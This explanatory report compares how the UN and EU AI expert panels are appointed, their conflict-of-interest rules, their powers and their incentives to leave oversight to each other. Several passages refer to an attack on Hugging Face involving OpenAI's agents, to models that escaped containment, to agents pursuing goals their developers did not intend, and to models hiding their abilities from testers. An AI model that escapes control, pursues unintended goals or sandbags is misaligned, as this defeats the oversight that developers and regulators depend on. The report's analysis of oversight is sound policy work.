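Somebody would have to choose the members of a body that assigned evaluators to developers. Governments could do this together, and in 2026 two panels of AI experts began work under rules that many governments had negotiated. The United Nations appointed 40 people to report on AI to all its member states. The European Union appointed 60 to help enforce its AI Act, which includes safety rules for the developers of the most capable models.

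### How the UN filled 40 seats

In September 2024, the UN decided to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but its members did not take office until February 2026. Negotiations over the panel's rules took up much of that time. Morse (2025), in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, advised on a first draft of the rules from March 2025, and by July the UN (2025) had reached a fourth revision.

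The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required the Secretary-General to hold an open competition and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to consider governments' nominations, balance the list by region and sex, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. UN staff could not apply.

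The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat, according to its *FAQ*. The UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, as described in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The United States complained that the selection was not transparent, Inquirer Plus reported.

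On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* describes his job more narrowly, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank.

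Members serve for three years without pay, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. They must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might bias them, but the resolution does not bar anyone because of those interests or require the UN to publish the disclosures. At least five members work for companies that develop AI: Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Sberbank.

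The resolution contains no procedure for dismissing a member. The Assembly can question the panel's two chairs up to twice a year, and it may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, about halfway through the members' appointments. Its main sanction is therefore to change those terms of reference, which would affect all 40 members however well each has worked.

### Europe's national quotas

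The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose the members of the EU panel, but the member states had to approve its selection rules. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, reports that the states used this power to press for national quotas. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU and a few closely linked countries. Each of those countries should have between one and three experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

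The Commission took applications in the summer of 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026. When candidates were equally qualified, it preferred the underrepresented sex (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Members are paid for their contributions and travel costs (CEPIS, *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*). Their two-year terms are renewable, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the Commission.

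The EU has stricter rules on conflicts of interest than the UN. Under the regulation that set up the EU's panel, experts should be independent of every AI provider and declare their interests publicly (European Commission, 2025). One reason is that the panel's advice can lead to action against a company, which can then challenge it in court. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warns that companies will win such cases if the panel is not objectively impartial. It also argues that the industry has spent so much on universities and think tanks that the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts. If so, excluding the companies' own employees removes only the most obvious conflicts.

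Professional evaluators are a difficult case. Panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Few people know more than he does about how models deceive their testers, but Apollo needs developers' permission for some of its work. The declarations of interest at least let outsiders look for such ties.

### What each panel can see and do

| | UN panel | EU panel |
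|---|---|---|
| Appointing authority | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Members | 40 | 60 |
| Term | Three years | Two years, renewable |
| Limits by country | At most two people | One to three from each EU or closely linked country |
| Developers' employees | Allowed if they disclose it | Not allowed |
| Pay | None | For specific contributions |
| Access to unreleased models | No right of its own | Only through the AI Office, and perhaps not to prototypes |
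| Strongest power | To publish its findings | To send the AI Office a formal alert |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough for the Act's stricter rules to apply. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Office may then investigate, but the Act does not oblige it to.

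If the Commission does investigate, it has much stronger powers than the panel. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that from August 2026 companies must answer the Commission's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Like the advisory councils at Google and Axon, the EU panel cannot stop anything itself, but its warnings go to a regulator rather than to the company that wants to sell the product.

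These powers may have a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The prototype that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face might fall outside the definition.

Under the resolution, the UN panel's task is to analyse existing research. It has no right to demand anything from a developer. Its members from Google DeepMind and Meta may know about unreleased models, but would presumably need their employers' permission to share what they know.

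The two panels also have different kinds of expertise. The UN panel's members include a physicist who studies space radiation, a specialist in children's rights and the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs it with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That range suits a panel that has to report on subjects from health care to jobs. The Commission looked for narrower skills, such as testing what models can do, and its panel is probably better equipped to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. Bengio belongs to both panels, so they are not completely independent of each other.

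### A brief in September and questions in November

The UN panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face and 26 days after the detailed reports on the attack. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), concludes that stopping this attack does not show that people can control more capable agents. It identifies three conditions for losing control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, is able to pursue it, and works in an environment that lets it. The panel found all three in this case but did not predict a severe loss of control.

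Two months is quick for a committee of 40 unpaid people on several continents. It probably helped that no government had to approve the text. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures for the panel and settled for a vague resolution. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, an assembly of all member states decides the procedures. The vagueness also has a drawback, because the resolution does not tell the members how to settle disagreements. Britain's representative urged them to agree on rules for this and publish them.

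The panel was independent, but it had no investigators or evidence of its own. If the outside firms that studied the attack misread the agents' messages, the panel could easily repeat the mistake.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel's brief and some of the research it cites treat text from a language model as evidence of a humanlike mind. They also accuse the panel of presenting a company's careless security as a technical mystery. The second criticism is only partly fair. In its announcement, the panel calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, and Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the brief discusses making companies pay for harm. But the panel also describes the agents' goals as the graver concern, so the two sides disagree about what matters most.

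Other critics question the panel's finances and connections. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* points out that three rich governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for its work. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not necessarily break the UN's rules, which require members to disclose their interests but not to give them up. Publishing each member's disclosures, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts, would let readers judge those ties.

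The EU panel was slower. It held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to an August report by Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The panel then suggested questions for further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether each case affected the EU, and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members were still deciding what to study first, and mentions no formal alert.

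Speed is therefore a poor way to compare the two panels. The UN's brief came before the EU's questions, but it relied on what OpenAI and its chosen investigators had published. The companies must by law answer the EU's questions, and their answers could cover the weeks in May and June that the outside investigators did not examine.

### When every overseer waits for another

By the end of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with the Foundation's safety committee, outside evaluators, state attorneys general, the AI Office and two international panels. The political scientist Sean Gailmard showed in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (2009) why adding overseers can fail to increase oversight. If one overseer's investigation informs all the others, each has a reason to leave the investigating to somebody else.

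Suppose that checking a developer's tests would cost an overseer 6 and bring a benefit of 4 to each of three overseers. An overseer who acts alone gets

4 − 6 = −2,

so none of them acts, although the check would bring the three a total benefit of 12 for a cost of 6. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay 2 and be 2 better off.

Oversight can fail even when a check is worth the effort for one overseer acting alone. Suppose a check is worth 4 to every overseer and takes effort equivalent to 3. A single overseer would always check, for a net gain of 1. With several overseers, each would rather get the full 4 from someone else's work. If they can't coordinate, each does equally well by checking or waiting when there is a 25% chance that somebody else will check, since 25% of 4 is also 1. Each therefore checks 25% of the time if there are two overseers, and only about 13% of the time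 if there are three.

| Number of overseers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0% |
| Two | 25% | 56% |
| Three | 13% | 65% |

Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site may make it less safe, because each guard may rely on the others to stay alert. The site's managers may also take more risks because they feel well protected. A developer could likewise release a riskier model because six bodies were watching it.

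The events of 2026 give little support to the fear that overseers will leave the work to each other. After the attack on Hugging Face, nearly everyone who could investigate did. But the attack was famous, and a public body that ignored it would have looked negligent. Free-riding is more likely with dull work, such as reading the test results of a model that has not yet done anything wrong. Outsiders are also much less likely to notice if nobody does that work.

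The same problem can arise inside a panel. If five members of the UN panel write a good report, all 40 share the credit and none is paid. To prevent this, the resolution requires candidates to promise to take a substantial part in the work. The EU pays its panel members for specific contributions, which should work better because members who don't contribute aren't paid.

### Bargaining over candidates

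Several appointing authorities may also block each other's candidates. Suppose three governments must all accept an expert who will look for hidden dangers in AI models. One candidate would find a danger 80% of the time, but she has criticised the first government's largest developer. Another would find it 75% of the time, but the second government distrusts his employer. A third would find it only 60% of the time but has never said anything controversial, so the governments appoint the third candidate.

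The problem gets worse with more governments. If each government independently objects to one able candidate in five, 51% of able candidates draw no objection from three governments (0.8³), but only about 1% draw none from twenty.

The UN avoided this by having the Assembly vote once on the whole list, so Ukraine could not block the Russian nominee and the United States could not block anyone. The drawback was that governments could not reject one bad choice without rejecting the other 39. Mexico's representative regretted that anyone had called a vote on the list as a whole. Although the Assembly formally appointed the members, the procedure also gave the Secretary-General considerable control, because he chose the 40 candidates from 2,600 applicants.

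The EU guaranteed seats to its member states. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI, and he wanted the Commission to use an exception for countries without a suitable candidate. The published list has at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries and from Norway and Iceland, but nobody from Liechtenstein.

Suppose 10 of the 60 members were chosen only for their nationality and know too little to judge an advanced model. If all 60 vote on whether a model is dangerous, those 10 could decide a close vote. If the panel gives the question to its five best specialists instead, the 10 do no harm as long as those five are among the other 50. A quota therefore does less harm on a large panel that divides up its work than on a small committee that votes on everything.

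Nationality quotas also restrict the choice less than they seem to. Only two members of the UN panel count as American, but eight have posts at American universities. Iran's member teaches at Carnegie Mellon and Senegal's at Princeton. The UN could therefore recruit from leading American departments without breaking its limit, though some members may know less about conditions in their home countries than a reader of the list would assume.

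### What a balanced panel can add

The need for agreement can keep out partisans as well as experts. Suppose candidates are scored from −10, for someone who always sides with one government, to +10, for someone who always sides with its rival. Each government would appoint a loyal supporter if it chose alone, but will accept anyone within 12 points of its own end of the scale. The first accepts candidates from −10 to +2 and the second those from −2 to +10, so they can agree only on people between −2 and +2.

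This argument does not describe the UN panel well, because no single government could block a member. The UN instead tried to balance people with different loyalties. Employees of American technology companies sit beside an employee of a Russian state-owned bank, and no country or company has more than two of the 40 seats. It is too early to tell whether this balance prevents bias. The panel has not published a record of its discussions, so outsiders cannot see whether members defended their employers or governments.

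Appointers from different countries may also find people with knowledge that no single appointer would have looked for. The UN panel includes a co-founder of the African-language project Masakhane, the leader of a Southeast Asian language model and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. They may notice dangers that a group of Californian engineers would miss. This matters because, under the jury theorem, adding members does little to improve a group's judgment if they all make the same mistakes. But the September brief did little to test this advantage, because it was about an American company's security failure.

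Governments may be more willing to accept findings from experts they helped to appoint. The 117 votes suggest broad support for the panel, and the Secretary-General publicly backed its brief. On the day the brief came out, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, but they had probably agreed on most of the wording before they could read the brief.

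The United States matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. Its government voted against the panel. El Cronista reported that, in the same week as the brief, President Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI. Two of the panel's members are American, but that has evidently not been enough to win his support.
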